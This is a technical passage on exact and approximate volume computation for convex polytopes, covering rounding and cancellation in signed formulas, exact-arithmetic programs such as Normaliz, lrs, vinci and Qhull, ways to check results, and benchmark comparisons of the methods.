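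Both come from the side $x = 1$. Along this side, $c \cdot x$ changes by only $\varepsilon$, and the formula divides by that change at both ends. The two terms have opposite signs because $c \cdot x$ increases as you move away from one end and decreases as you move away from the other. The same happens on any polytope with an edge almost perpendicular to $c$.

Such edges are hard to avoid. The random test polytope rh-10-25 has 7,724 vertices with ten edges at each, for a total of 38,620 edges. If they point in random directions, the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the most nearly perpendicular edge is typically around $10^{-5}$.

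### Condition numbers

The condition number of a sum measures how much cancellation it contains. For terms $t_v$ it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_v |t_v|}{\left|\sum_v t_v\right|}.$$

Rounding changes each term by about one part in $10^{16}$, so it can change the total by about $\kappa$ parts in $10^{16}$, a loss of about $\log_{10} \kappa$ digits. For the square above, $\kappa = 1/\varepsilon + 1 + \varepsilon$, which is at least 3.

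For a $d$-dimensional cube with $c = (1, \dots, 1)$, we can compute $\kappa$ exactly. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ vertices with $k$ ones, and each contributes a term of size $k^d/d!$ when $q = 0$. Setting $q = -d/2$ moves the extra hyperplane to the centre of the cube and replaces $k$ with $|k - d/2|$ in that term.

| Dimension | $\kappa$ with $q = 0$ | $\kappa$ with $q = -d/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,000 | 13 |
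| 20 | $1.0 \cdot 10^{10}$ | 550 |
| 30 | $2.9 \cdot 10^{15}$ | 28,000 |

In dimension 30, double precision gives almost no correct digits without the shift and about eleven with it. The shift takes no extra computation, so it is worth making. But it does not make up for a bad choice of $c$. On the square with $c = (1, \varepsilon)$, moving the line to the centre only halves $\kappa$.

The cube is also an unusually easy example, because one vector works for all its edges. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (2018) uses Lawrence's formula for simplices cut by hyperplanes, which arise in models of investment portfolios. It reports very unstable floating-point results above dimension 30 and calls rational arithmetic indispensable there.

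A volume can also be sensitive to errors in the input, whatever method we use. If every facet moves outwards by a small distance $\delta$, the volume grows by about $\delta$ times the surface area. The trapezoid has a perimeter of about 2.2 and an area of 0.1875, so shifting its sides by $10^{-16}$ changes the area by about one part in $10^{15}$. If a computed area has a much larger relative error than this, the method is probably at fault.

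For a strip of length 1 and width $10^{-10}$, the same shift causes a larger relative error, two parts in a million, but changes the area by only $2 \cdot 10^{-16}$. The absolute error is what matters when a verifier adds up violating areas, so thin regions add little error to the total unless there are a great many of them.

### Signed sums that failed

In tests that Büeler, Enge and Fukuda reported in 1998, some summands were up to $10^{14}$ times the volume, so cancellation leaves about two accurate digits in double precision. When Enge repeated the tests, the plain version of Lawrence's method still gave acceptable volumes for all seven simple polytopes in the collection, the largest being the 14-dimensional cube. The version that handles non-simple vertices failed every time. Enge suspects a mismatch with the newer copy of lrs, but advises against the method in any case, at least with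 a random hyperplane.

The random hyperplane also makes the errors hard to reproduce. Enge's program used a fixed seed, but the modern machine generated different random numbers from that seed, so the program added and subtracted different simplices. Anyone who publishes a floating-point volume computed this way should also publish $c$ and $q$.

A more extreme case is the polytope that compares four voting schemes, for which vinci's Lawrence routine returned $9.29 \cdot 10^{-8}$ instead of $1.26 \cdot 10^{-25}$. In sixteen-digit arithmetic, an error of that size is consistent with terms of around $10^8$ or $10^9$, so the program would have needed about 34 digits to get even the first digit of the volume right. For larger voting problems, Bruns reports terms that easily reach $10^{100}$ in sums whose total may be near $10^{-6}$.

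A quick comparison with an upper bound would have exposed vinci's error. The polytope lies inside the simplex spanned by the origin and 24 unit vectors, which has volume $1/24!$, or about $1.6 \cdot 10^{-24}$. The computed volume is more than $10^{16}$ times this bound. A verifier can similarly check that the computed volume of a region is not negative and does not exceed the volume of the input box.

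### Why positive sums are safer, and how they still fail

A triangulation divides the polytope into parts, so all the terms are positive and $\kappa = 1$. Adding $N$ positive numbers one after another in double precision gives a relative error of at most about $N \cdot 10^{-16}$. With a billion simplices, the sum would lose at most about nine of its sixteen digits, and usually far fewer, because the rounding errors partly cancel.

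The individual determinants can still lose digits. Suppose a region is $10^{-6}$ wide and its vertices have coordinates near 1. Each coordinate has an error of about $10^{-16}$, and subtracting one vertex from another leaves an edge of length $10^{-6}$ with the same error. The edge is then correct to about ten digits instead of sixteen.

Rounding causes a worse problem when it makes the program choose the wrong simplices. To decide whether a facet is visible from a new vertex, the program checks the sign of a computed distance. If the true distance is tiny, rounding can flip the sign. The program may then leave a gap in the triangulation or cover some part twice, and adding the volumes accurately does not correct either error.

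vinci's Delaunay option seems to have had a problem of this kind. It used Qhull to triangulate the polytope by the lifting method and then added up the determinants. The volumes were wrong on all four of the random simple polytopes, both in the original tests and in Enge's. The developers considered this option too unstable and removed it before they released the program.

The settings may be part of the cause. Enge's log shows that vinci called Qhull with the option `Q0`, which ignores precision problems. According to the Qhull manual, the output can then be "arbitrarily bad". Qhull reported precision problems even on a square, whose lifted corners all lie in one plane.

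### Merged and joggled facets

By default, Qhull handles doubtful signs by merging facets. If it cannot establish that two neighbouring facets form a convex edge, it merges one of them with a neighbour. This produces a "thick" facet, described by an inner and an outer plane, with the exact hull between them. In Qhull's tests, the largest gap was about 30 times the largest rounding error in a distance.

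The option `QJ` instead joggles the input by moving every coordinate by a small random amount, and starts again with a larger amount if problems remain. For a cube, the manual reports that a precision error still occurs in 98% of runs with a joggle of $10^{-15}$ and in 0.2% with $10^{-12}$. With a thousand points on the cube's surface, there are many more chances for an error, and a joggle of $10^{-12}$ fails 87% of the time. Qhull therefore starts with a joggle of 30,000 times the largest rounding error.

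Multiplying these distances by the surface area converts them to volumes. Suppose the rounding error in a distance is $10^{-15}$. For the unit cube, whose surface area is 6, merged facets leave an uncertainty of about $2 \cdot 10^{-13}$ in the volume, while joggling can change the volume by up to about $2 \cdot 10^{-10}$. Either error is small enough for most purposes, but a region only $10^{-11}$ wide is thinner than the joggle, so its computed volume may be several times too large or too small.

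Qhull's option `FA` reports both the surface area and the volume, so users can make this estimate for their own polytopes. The estimate is not a proof, because Qhull's error bound comes from experience and neither merging nor joggling puts an upper limit on the width of a facet. In five or more dimensions, an input point can also end up outside the computed hull. The option `Tv`, which should be on in any run whose volume matters, tests for this and checks that neighbouring facets are clearly convex.

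Some programs use exact arithmetic to determine the signs of determinants. Clarkson's *hull* program limits the input to about fifteen digits and computes most determinants in floating point, switching to exact arithmetic only when a determinant is close to zero. The geometry library CGAL also avoids wrong signs, and it handles special positions by a symbolic perturbation that leaves the coordinates unchanged.

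### Exact fractions and what they cost

With whole numbers and fractions of unlimited length, cancellation does no harm. The input must be exact as well, but this is easy for a neural network, because every floating-point weight already is a fraction. A 32-bit weight that prints as 0.1, for example, is really $13421773/134217728$. A verifier should convert the stored number, since using $1/10$ would describe a slightly different network. (Rounding inside the network as it runs is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

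Exact arithmetic produces long numbers. A 32-bit weight has 24 significant binary digits, and multiplying two numbers adds their lengths. In the third layer of a network, a region's inequalities contain products of three weights, which have about 72 binary digits. For ten inputs, the determinant of the coefficients of ten such inequalities has around 700 digits, and more if the weights differ greatly in size.

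Signed formulas make the fractions longer still, because the entries of $c$ appear in the denominators. For the trapezoid with $c = (101, 10)$ and $q = 0$, Lawrence's formula gives

$$\frac{97969}{29120} - \frac{999}{320} + \frac{111}{20} - \frac{10201}{1820} = \frac{5460}{29120} = \frac{3}{16}.$$

The common denominator is 29,120, although the area has a denominator of only 16. In high dimension, a suitable $c$ almost inevitably has large entries, and millions of terms introduce millions of different factors. Nearly all of these cancel in the final sum, but a program that adds the fractions one by one has to carry them until then. According to Bruns, the additions can easily take 99% of the computation time. In extreme cases the numerators and denominators fill gigabytes, and the computation never finishes.

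Normaliz reduces this work by adding the fractions in stages. It keeps a list of subtotals $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$ and adds each new term to $q_0$. Once $q_0$ contains eight terms, Normaliz adds it to $q_1$ and starts $q_0$ again with the next term. It does the same with $q_1$ and each later subtotal. After 20 terms, for example, $q_0$ holds the last four and $q_1$ the first 16. At the end, Normaliz adds all the subtotals together.

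With the staged method, Normaliz rarely works with the long fractions. Suppose we add a million fractions and each brings in a new denominator of the same length $L$. A single running total would grow in length from $L$ to a million times $L$, and the lengths of all the intermediate results would add up to about $5 \cdot 10^{11} L$. In the staged method, each level of the list contributes about $4.5 \cdot 10^6 L$ and seven levels are enough, so the total is about $3 \cdot 10^7 L$, less than a ten-thousandth as much.

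Normaliz first tries 64-bit integers and restarts with integers of unlimited size only if a number becomes too large. Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, did most of their work with 64-bit integers. For one polytope in dimension 119, even the volumes of the simplices fit in 64 bits.

### Fixed precision

If the fractions are still too long to add, the user can switch to fixed precision, which by default truncates each simplex volume to 100 decimal places. This adds an error of at most $10^{-100}$ per simplex.

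Bruns and Ichim tested fixed precision on the probability that an election with five candidates has a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. The exact probability is a fraction with a 69-digit numerator and a 70-digit denominator, about 0.7526. The sum has 6,572,904 terms, so the error is guaranteed to be below $6{,}572{,}904 \cdot 10^{-100}$, which is less than $10^{-93}$. Only the last four of the 100 decimals were wrong. The actual error was $4752 \cdot 10^{-100}$, about 1,400 times smaller than the guaranteed bound, because the errors from truncating positive and negative terms partly cancel. The final step took 13.9 seconds with fixed precision and 52.5 seconds with full precision.

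Fixed precision works where floating point fails because it limits the absolute error of each term. A double-precision number of size $10^{100}$ has an error of around $10^{84}$. With fixed precision, Normaliz keeps all the digits before the decimal point and the first 100 after it.

We can recover an exact fraction from enough decimals. If we know the denominator is at most $B$ and the error is below $1/(2B^2)$, only one fraction fits, and the standard continued-fraction algorithm finds it. For the Condorcet probability, this would take 146 decimals. But $B$ is hard to know in advance, and a safe bound is often far larger than the true denominator.

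For some polytopes, no summation method makes the exact volume practical to compute, because the fraction has too many digits. Lawrence found polytopes for which the number of digits in the denominator grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input, which settled a question that Dyer and Frieze had asked. In dimension 40, the input fits on a few dozen printed pages, but the denominator has more than 400 billion digits.

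The same polytopes are a severe test of cancellation. In dimension 20, Lawrence's sum for them has about a million terms, each between $3 \cdot 10^{44}$ and $7 \cdot 10^{44}$ in absolute value, but the terms add up to less than 1 because the polytope fits inside the unit cube. From dimension 13 onwards, the terms exceed $10^{17}$ and double precision cannot give a single correct digit. Fixed precision works well in both dimensions, and most applications need only a few dozen decimals of the volume.

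### Checking a computed volume

Exact arithmetic does not protect against a missing vertex, a forgotten inequality or a bug. Different checks catch different mistakes.

A result can be checked by computing the volume with two methods that have as little as possible in common. If a program loses the trapezoid's corner $(1,1)$, Cohen and Hickey's method and HOT will both work from the same incomplete list of vertices. Lasserre's method uses only the inequalities, so it still gives $3/16$, while triangulating the three remaining vertices gives $1/16$. But if the input lacks an inequality, all the methods will compute the volume of the same wrong polytope.

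The total in Lawrence's formula does not depend on $c$ or $q$, so recomputing it with a different value of either one checks the result. Changing $q$ is faster, because the determinants and the $\gamma_i$ stay the same. For example, if the corner $(1,1)$ is left out, the trapezoid's sum with $c = (2,1)$ is $-21/16$ for $q = 0$ but $3/16$ for $q = -3$, which shows that there is an error. Either value alone would be weaker evidence, and the sum for $q = -3$ even looks correct because the missing term is zero. In floating point, the spread of several totals also gives a rough idea of how many digits are correct.

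**A linear map.** Multiplying every point by a matrix $T$ multiplies the volume by $|\det T|$. If we double $x$ and triple $y$, the trapezoid's area should go from $3/16$ to $9/8$. To expose rounding errors, the matrix should mix the coordinates rather than just scale them by powers of 2, because binary floating-point numbers can be scaled by powers of 2 without new rounding. This test doesn't detect a gap in a triangulation, because a linear map multiplies the determinant of every simplex by the same factor. Translating the polytope is a good additional test for formulas that use the origin, such as Lasserre's, since the total should stay the same while the terms change.

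**Cutting the polytope.** When a polytope is cut into parts, their volumes must add up to the volume of the whole. The line $y = 1/2$ cuts the trapezoid into two mirror images, each with area $3/32$. A cut creates new vertices and facets, so a program has to compute the parts by different steps than the whole. In a network, every region has a natural cut between the acceptable inputs and the violating ones. In the right-hand region of the small network, these have areas $1/16$ and $3/16$, which add up to the region's area of $1/4$.

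Bruns and Ichim used a check of this kind on their largest problems. With five candidates and no ties, the results of all the two-way contests fall into 12 classes, whose probabilities must add up to 1, and the computed values do. Part of this agreement is automatic, because they obtained several of the probabilities by subtraction, but they computed the probabilities of the six classes without a Condorcet winner or loser from separate polytopes.

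Random sampling is imprecise but nearly independent of the other methods. With 10,000 random points in the unit square, the estimate for the trapezoid has a standard error of about 0.004. This would easily reveal the mistaken area of $5/16$ that results from reading rays as points, but not an error in the fourth decimal place. Bruns and Ichim compared three of their probabilities with older estimates from random elections. The exact values are 0.6143, 0.5090 and 0.8544, and the estimates were 0.6139, 0.5090 and 0.8541.

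For a network, we can draw random inputs from the box, run the network on each and count the violations. This tests the inequalities as well as the volumes, because it never uses the linear regions. If violations are very rare, the sample may contain none, and finding none among 10,000 points shows only that their share is probably below 0.03%.

Sampling a single polytope in high dimension requires a suitable body to draw from. The simplex that contains the four-candidate voting polytopes fills only $1/24!$ of the unit cube, so random points in the cube would almost never hit it. Random elections avoid this problem because they are drawn from the simplex itself.

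### Formally certified vertex lists

A proof can replace these tests for one part of the calculation, the list of vertices. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026) describes a checker that confirms whether such a list is complete and correct. The checker was developed in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. lrs finds the vertices, another program turns its output into a certificate, and the checker verifies the certificate with exact fractions, so nobody has to trust either of the first two programs.

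The method looks at directions. The normal cone of a vertex consists of all the directions in which that vertex is the furthest point of the polytope. Every direction has a furthest vertex, so a list is complete exactly when the normal cones of its vertices cover all directions. For the trapezoid, with angles measured anticlockwise from the positive $x$-axis, the cones are:

| Vertex | Directions |
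|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 0° to 135° |
| $(3/4, 3/4)$ | 135° to 180° |
| $(3/4, 1/4)$ | 180° to 225° |
| $(1, 0)$ | 225° to 360° |

If the list lacked $(1,1)$, no cone would cover the directions between 0° and 135°.

In higher dimensions, the certificate breaks the normal cones into tiles, each spanned by the normals of $d$ tight inequalities. Checking geometrically that the tiles cover every direction would mean solving a system of linear equations for every side of every tile. Allamigeon and colleagues do most of this check by counting. Every set of $d-1$ normals that forms a side must belong to an even number of tiles, and one test direction must lie in an odd number of tiles. As we move from the test direction to any other, the number of tiles containing our direction then changes by an even amount each time we cross a side. The number stays odd, so every direction lies in at least one tile.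 In the trapezoid without $(1,1)$, the normals at 0° and 135° would each belong to only one tile, so the check would fail.

This makes the checker fast. Compiled as an ordinary program, it took between 2% and 58% of the time lrs needed to find the vertices. For the 20-dimensional cube, it took about 32 seconds, compared with 55 for lrs. Preparing the certificate adds less than 20% of lrs's time for most polytopes and about 40% for cubes. Running the checker inside Rocq is slower and took about half an hour for the same cube. The formal proof still has a gap, because the Rocq code assumes the theorem that the counting rule guarantees full coverage, which Allamigeon and colleagues proved on paper.

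For a volume computation, a successful check would prove that the vertex list contains every vertex and no other points. It would also prove that the polytope is full-dimensional, and therefore has positive volume, and that it is bounded. The check would fail if a forgotten input box left the polytope unbounded. It would not show that the inequalities match the network or check any triangulation, determinant or sum.

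For a simple polytope, the remaining gap is fairly small. The checker confirms which inequalities are tight at each vertex, and Lawrence's formula needs no other data. Certifying the volume would then require a formal proof of the formula and a verified program that evaluates it with exact fractions.

A non-simple polytope needs a stronger check, because Lawrence's formula requires tiles that cover each normal cone exactly once. Tiles can pass Allamigeon and colleagues' counting rule even if they cover some directions three times, so some terms could be counted too often. An earlier checker by Allamigeon, Canu and Strub in effect verifies the whole triangulation, so it would be a better starting point for these polytopes, but it took between 15 and about 1,000 times as long in the published comparisons.

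## Choosing a method and a program

The fastest method for one polytope can be thousands of times slower than its rivals on another. The dimension matters, but so does the number of facets $m$ compared with the number of vertices $n$. Cubes have few facets and many vertices, which suits signed formulas. Cross-polytopes have the opposite proportions, which suits triangulation. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the volume*, says that no single algorithm works well for many different types of polytope. (Fukuda also recommends triangulation for nearly simple polytopes and signed decomposition for nearly simplicial ones, but the timings below point the other way.)

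### A decision procedure

1. Check whether the polytope is a simplex, a box, a linear image of a box, or a member of some other family with a known formula.
2. Remove the redundant inequalities and count the rest to get $m$. If you don't have the vertices, find them or use the upper bound on $n$ given further down.
3. If $n/m$ is below about 0.01, triangulate. If it is near 1, use Normaliz's descent or vinci's HOT. If it is in the hundreds or higher, use signed decomposition. In between, try two methods on a smaller polytope of the same kind.
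4. If a proof depends on the volume, use a program with exact arithmetic, such as Normaliz, lrs or LattE. Otherwise vinci is often faster, and HOT is the safest of its methods.
5. Estimate the number of simplices or terms before starting. On a large server, Normaliz has taken between one and eleven hours for sums of roughly 100 to 600 million terms.
6. If the number is out of reach and an approximate volume is enough, use random sampling.

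The description at hand can change the choice in step 3. Normaliz's signed decomposition and vinci's version of Lasserre's method need only the inequalities, while Normaliz's triangulation, lrs and Qhull can start from the vertices. A verifier has inequalities, and its regions are usually simple with many more vertices than facets, so signed decomposition is the natural first attempt. (In the plane $n = m$, and any method will do.)

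The first step can save a lot of work. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (Avis, Devroye and Deza, 2026) studies polytopes whose vertices describe the ways to divide a graph's nodes into two groups. If the graph is a cycle with $d$ edges, the polytope is the unit cube with $2^{d-1}$ corners cut off. The corners don't overlap and each has volume $1/d!$, so the volume is $1 - 2^{d-1}/d!$. In dimension 28 the polytope has more than 134 million vertices and more than 134 million facets, but computing its volume from the formula takes one line of arithmetic.

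### Growth on the cube

The table gives the main factor in each method's running time on a $d$-dimensional cube. It leaves out polynomial factors such as $d^3$.

| Method | What the factor counts | Growth | $d=5$ | $d=10$ | $d=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hickey | simplices | $d!$ | 120 | 3,628,800 | $1.3 \cdot 10^{12}$ |
| HOT | vertices, listed for every face | $4^d$ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | $1.1 \cdot 10^{9}$ |
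| Revised Lasserre | faces | $3^d$ | 243 | 59,049 | 14,348,907 |
| Lawrence | vertices | $2^d$ | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

In dimension 5 the differences hardly matter, and $d!$ is smaller than $4^d$ through dimension 8. Between dimensions 10 and 15, however, Cohen and Hickey's factor grows 360,360-fold, while Lawrence's grows only 32-fold.

Measured times follow the table only roughly. In Enge's tests, HOT was about 160 times slower on the 14-dimensional cube than on the 10-dimensional one, compared with a factor of $4^4 = 256$ in the table. Lasserre's method was 28 times slower instead of $3^4 = 81$ times, probably because moving the origin to a corner leaves far fewer faces to visit.

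### The 1998 comparison and its rerun

Büeler, Enge and Fukuda compared seven methods on 20 polytopes from seven families. These four polytopes from Enge's 2020 rerun show how the ranking reverses. Times are in seconds and exclude conversion between descriptions. A dash means Enge lists the method as intractable for that polytope.

| Polytope | $d$ | $n/m$ | Boundary triangulation | Cohen and Hickey | HOT | Lasserre | Lawrence |
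|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-14 | 14 | 585 | – | – | 35 | 0.093 | 0.15 |
| rh-10-25 (random inequalities) | 10 | 309 | – | 590 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| Fm-6 (a metric polytope) | 15 | 3 | 7,800 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 83 | – |
| cross-8 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1.1 | – |

The Lawrence column is for the version that requires a simple polytope. On rh-10-25, Lawrence's formula is almost 4,000 times faster than Cohen and Hickey's triangulation. On cross-8, the triangulation is about 1,800 times faster than Lasserre's method. HOT finishes on each of the four polytopes within 35 seconds, so it is a sensible choice for someone who knows little about the polytope.

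Lasserre's method takes 5.7 seconds on rh-10-25 only with the faster pivot rule. With vinci's default rule, it takes about 29 seconds and HOT is clearly faster. The default rule is slower because it eliminates different variables on different routes, so the program can reuse fewer of its stored face volumes. On Fm-6, Lasserre's method also needed almost 5 GB of memory to store volumes at every level.

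Including the conversion changes the ranking again. Starting from the inequalities of rh-10-25, finding the vertices takes 3.7 seconds, which brings the total to about 3.9 seconds with Lawrence's formula and 10.4 with HOT. Lasserre's method needs no vertices, so its time stays at 5.7 seconds. The conversion therefore reduces Lawrence's advantage over Lasserre from a factor of 38 to about 1.5.

For Fm-6, lrs took 100 seconds to do the conversion, which makes HOT slower overall than Lasserre's method. But in the 1997 measurements, cdd was at least 100 times faster than lrs at this conversion. If that still holds, HOT with cdd would need a second or two. On this polytope, the choice of conversion program matters more than the choice between the two volume methods.

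Enge's laptop was between 37 and 450 times faster than the 1997 workstation, depending on the polytope and method. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, which is not very surprising because Enge deliberately ran essentially the same code to test the effect of newer hardware rather than newer algorithms. The clock speed had risen only about 24-fold. Enge estimates that the growth in transistor numbers would have allowed a speedup of about 2,000 times, but chip makers had put many of the extra transistors into more processor cores, which the old programs don't use.

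### Where Normaliz's methods overtake one another

Normaliz uses many cores. Bruns gives a rule of thumb for choosing among its three algorithms: triangulation for few vertices and possibly many facets, descent for similar numbers of both, and signed decomposition for very few facets and many vertices. The program applies its own version of this rule, but often must choose before both numbers are available, so the user can override its choice.

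Comparing timings from Bruns with those from Bruns and Ichim makes the rule more precise. All the timings come from the same server, but triangulation and descent used 20 threads while signed decomposition used 32, so only large differences between the last two columns are meaningful.

| Polytope | $d$ | $n/m$ | Triangulation | Descent | Signed decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyclo60 (number theory) | 16 | 0.00009 | 40 s | 3.2 h | – |
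| A443 (contingency tables) | 29 | 0.01 | 1.6 s | 18 s | – |
| bool mod S5 (ranking) | 26 | 0.5 | 70 min | 2.5 min | – |
| lin ord S6 (ranking) | 15 | 0.8 | 19 min | 2.4 min | – |
| strict Borda (voting) | 23 | 193 | 5.5 h | 25 s | 1.7 s |
| 24-dimensional cube | 24 | 350,000 | too large | 12 h | 2.2 min |

Descent becomes faster than triangulation somewhere between 0.01 and 0.5 vertices per facet, and signed decomposition becomes faster than descent somewhere between 0.8 and 193. The Birkhoff polytopes help narrow the second range. For $6 \times 6$ matrices, with 20 vertices per facet, symmetric descent took 3.6 seconds and signed decomposition took 3.1 seconds. For $7 \times 7$ matrices, with 103 vertices per facet, symmetric descent took 38 minutes and signed decomposition took less than 6 minutes. Descent could use the symmetries of these polytopes, so on less symmetric ones signed decomposition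 may become faster at fewer vertices per facet.

Polytopes whose facets are all simplices are an exception, because descent can stop after one step. For the 20-dimensional cross-polytope, which has 40 vertices and over a million facets, descent took 12 seconds and triangulation took 13.

### Does exact computation stop near dimension 15?

Papers on random sampling often say that exact programs stop at a fairly low dimension. Ge, Ma and Zhang (2014), in *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes*, put the practical limit around dimension 10. Chalkis and Fisikopoulos (2020), in *Volesti*, say that geometry, a package for the statistics language R, generally fails to finish in dimension 20 and above. Bruns and Ichim quote Emiris and Fisikopoulos, who wrote that several packages, including Normaliz, "cannot handle general polytopes for dimension $d>15$", and reply that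 they cannot fully support this claim.

The old comparison already contained a counterexample at the limit itself. The cut polytope of the complete graph on six nodes has dimension 15, with 32 vertices and 368 facets. HOT took 23 seconds to compute its volume in 1997 and 0.32 seconds in 2020. Normaliz's later results with signed decomposition go much further:

| Polytope | $d$ | $m$ | Terms | Memory | Time |
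|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 28 | 56 | 268 million | 127 GB | 1.0 h |
| Birkhoff, $8 \times 8$ | 49 | 64 | 11 billion | 216 GB | 18 h |
| Condorcet | 119 | 124 | 6.6 million | 1.7 GB | 70 s |
| PlurVsRunoff | 119 | 125 | 94 million | 26 GB | 1.7 h |
| CWand2nd | 119 | 126 | 609 million | 56 GB | 11 h |
| CondEffPlurRunoff | 119 | 127 | 5.5 billion | 113 GB | 13.5 h, plus cluster |
| CondEffPlur | 119 | 128 | 39 billion | 646 GB | 125 h, plus cluster |

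The last five polytopes describe elections with five candidates and come from cones of dimension 120. Bruns ran all of this on a server with 44 cores and 1 TB of memory, using 32 threads. For the two largest polytopes, a computing cluster did the final summation, which took less than nine hours for CondEffPlur. (Bruns used the cube as a test. Normaliz normally recognises it and returns the volume in about 0.01 seconds.)

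Why is a 119-dimensional polytope so much easier than a 28-dimensional cube? It has hardly any more facets than a simplex, which would have 120 in that dimension. By McMullen's upper bound theorem, a $d$-dimensional polytope with $m$ facets has at most

$$\binom{m - \lceil d/2 \rceil}{m-d} + \binom{m - \lfloor d/2 \rfloor - 1}{m-d}$$

vertices. The same number limits the terms in the signed sum, because splitting the non-simple vertices by tiny shifts gives a simple polytope with no more facets. For $d = 119$ and $m = 124$, the limit is about 15 million, and the actual number is 6.6 million. Each extra facet raises the limit sharply. It is about 99 billion for $m = 128$. From one voting polytope to the next in the table, with one more facet each time, the number of terms grows by a factor of between 6 and 15.

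For less special polytopes, the statement about dimension 15 is a reasonable guide. A polytope with three times as many facets as dimensions can have up to about 21 million vertices in dimension 15, but 12 billion in dimension 20. Polytopes with random inequalities don't reach this maximum, but they can come fairly close. For example, rh-10-25 has 7,724 vertices, and its maximum is 19,380. So a region with 15 inputs and 45 needed inequalities should be manageable for Normaliz on a large machine, while one with 20 inputs and 60 needed inequalities may not be.

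Avis and colleagues provide an example of the limit in practice. They used lrs and Normaliz to find exact volumes of metric polytopes, which consist of the possible distances between $k$ points under certain triangle inequalities. For seven points, the polytope has dimension 21 and 140 facets, and its volume is

$$\frac{3586321206047}{9206753675223604500}.$$

For eight points, it has dimension 28 and 224 facets, and they could not compute its exact volume. The cube of the same dimension has a quarter as many facets, and Normaliz computed its volume in an hour.

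A specialised method can also handle larger polytopes. Normaliz's general algorithms reached the $8 \times 8$ Birkhoff polytope, but Bruns reports that Beck and Pixton had already computed the volumes up to $10 \times 10$, in dimension 81, with a method based on residues from complex analysis.

### Comparing the programs

The table covers volume computation only, and some of the programs accept more kinds of input for other tasks.

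| Program | Input for a volume | Arithmetic | Guarantee | Latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliz | inequalities or vertices | exact | exact fraction, or a proved error bound | 3.11.1 (2026) |
| lrs | vertices | exact | exact fraction | 7.3 (in use in 2026) |
| LattE integrale | inequalities or vertices | exact | exact fraction | 1.7.6 |
| vinci | both for HOT, inequalities for Lasserre | floating point | none | 1.0.5 (2003) |
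| Qhull | points | floating point | none, but it reports facet widths | 2019.1 (as of 2020) |

Normaliz has the widest choice of methods and is under active development. openSUSE's *Compare commits* (2025) records an October 2025 update to version 3.11.0, which fixed a bug in the evaluation of subdivided simplices. *FEDORA-2026-983a11052b* (jplesnik, 2026), an update notice for the Linux distribution Fedora, includes version 3.11.1. Anyone who publishes a volume should state the program's version because of bugs like the one fixed in 3.11.0.

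lrs is a good second program for checking Normaliz, because its code is independent and also exact. It finds volumes by boundary triangulation, so it is a poor choice for polytopes with many vertices. On the 10-dimensional cube it took 4,400 seconds in Enge's rerun, compared with 0.22 for HOT.

LattE is most useful when the inputs have a polynomial density, since it can integrate the density as well as compute volumes. Normaliz can also integrate polynomials. LattE's development moved to GitHub with version 1.7.4 in September 2018, according to its release history. SageMath's package is two minor versions newer than that one.

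vinci has not changed since 2003, but it still works. ManKier's *Package vinci* lists version 1.0.5, and Enge found that the published code compiled without any changes. It has several practical limits. It doesn't convert between descriptions, so HOT needs help from cdd or lrs. Its version of Lasserre's method stops at 254 facets. For a flat polytope it returns a volume of 0, which is what a verifier wants but is useless for measuring the flat polytope itself. Bruns and Ichim got round this for some voting polytopes by adding the origin as an extra vertex, which makes a full-dimensional pyramid, and then dividing out the height.

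Qhull is convenient for low-dimensional regions when a proved volume isn't needed, because many scientific packages include it. The version in the table dates from Enge's article, so there may be a newer one.

The number of processor cores also affects the choice. In Bruns and Ichim's tests, Normaliz's descent ran about 12 times faster on 16 threads than on one, and about 17 times faster on 32. vinci uses a single thread. On the polytope used to compare four voting schemes, descent with 20 threads took 4.9 hours and gave an exact fraction, while HOT took 7.9 hours.

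### When sampling becomes the better tool

Since random points from a surrounding box would almost never hit a small polytope in high dimension, PolyVest, the program of Ge and colleagues, breaks the problem into many easy ratios:

1. Apply a linear map that makes the polytope rounder, so that it contains the ball of radius 1 and lies inside the ball of radius $2d$.
2. Place further balls between these two, each with twice the volume of the one before.
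3. Intersect the polytope with every ball. Each intersection has at most twice the volume of the previous one.
4. Take a random walk through each intersection and count how many of its points lie in the next smaller one. This gives an estimate of the ratio of their volumes.
5. Multiply the volume of the smallest ball by all the ratios, and undo the effect of the linear map.

There are 44 ratios in dimension 10 and 253 in dimension 40. PolyVest starts with the largest intersection so that it can reuse the points that land in smaller ones, which cuts the running time by more than 70% on many polytopes.

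Ge and colleagues compared PolyVest with vinci on one core. Times are in seconds, and those for HOT and Lawrence exclude the time spent finding the vertices. A dash means the method was too slow or they did not run it.

| Polytope | PolyVest | Lasserre | HOT | Lawrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional cube | 0.38 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 15-dimensional cube | 1.8 | 0.3 | 213 | 0.16 |
| 20-dimensional cube | 4.5 | – | – | 8.1 |
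| 40-dimensional cube | 73 | – | – | – |
| rh-10-25 | 0.26 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| rh-10-30 | 0.28 | 660 | 5.8 | 0.14 |

Adding five inequalities to the random polytope made Lasserre's method more than 100 times slower but hardly affected PolyVest. Ge and colleagues also found PolyVest faster than Lawrence's method on random polytopes from around dimension 15, once they included the time for finding vertices. These results are from 2014, and both exact and approximate methods have improved since. For example, Normaliz's signed decomposition needs no vertex list.

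The required accuracy matters as much as the dimension. PolyVest's 95% intervals had widths between 12% and 23% of the volume. Making an interval ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many samples. On rh-10-25, a run of 0.26 seconds gives an interval about 13% wide, so narrowing it to 0.1% would take over an hour. Finding the vertices and applying Lawrence's formula took about four seconds on Enge's laptop. The machines differ, but this suggests that exact computation is faster on this polytope when the interval must be narrower than about 3%.

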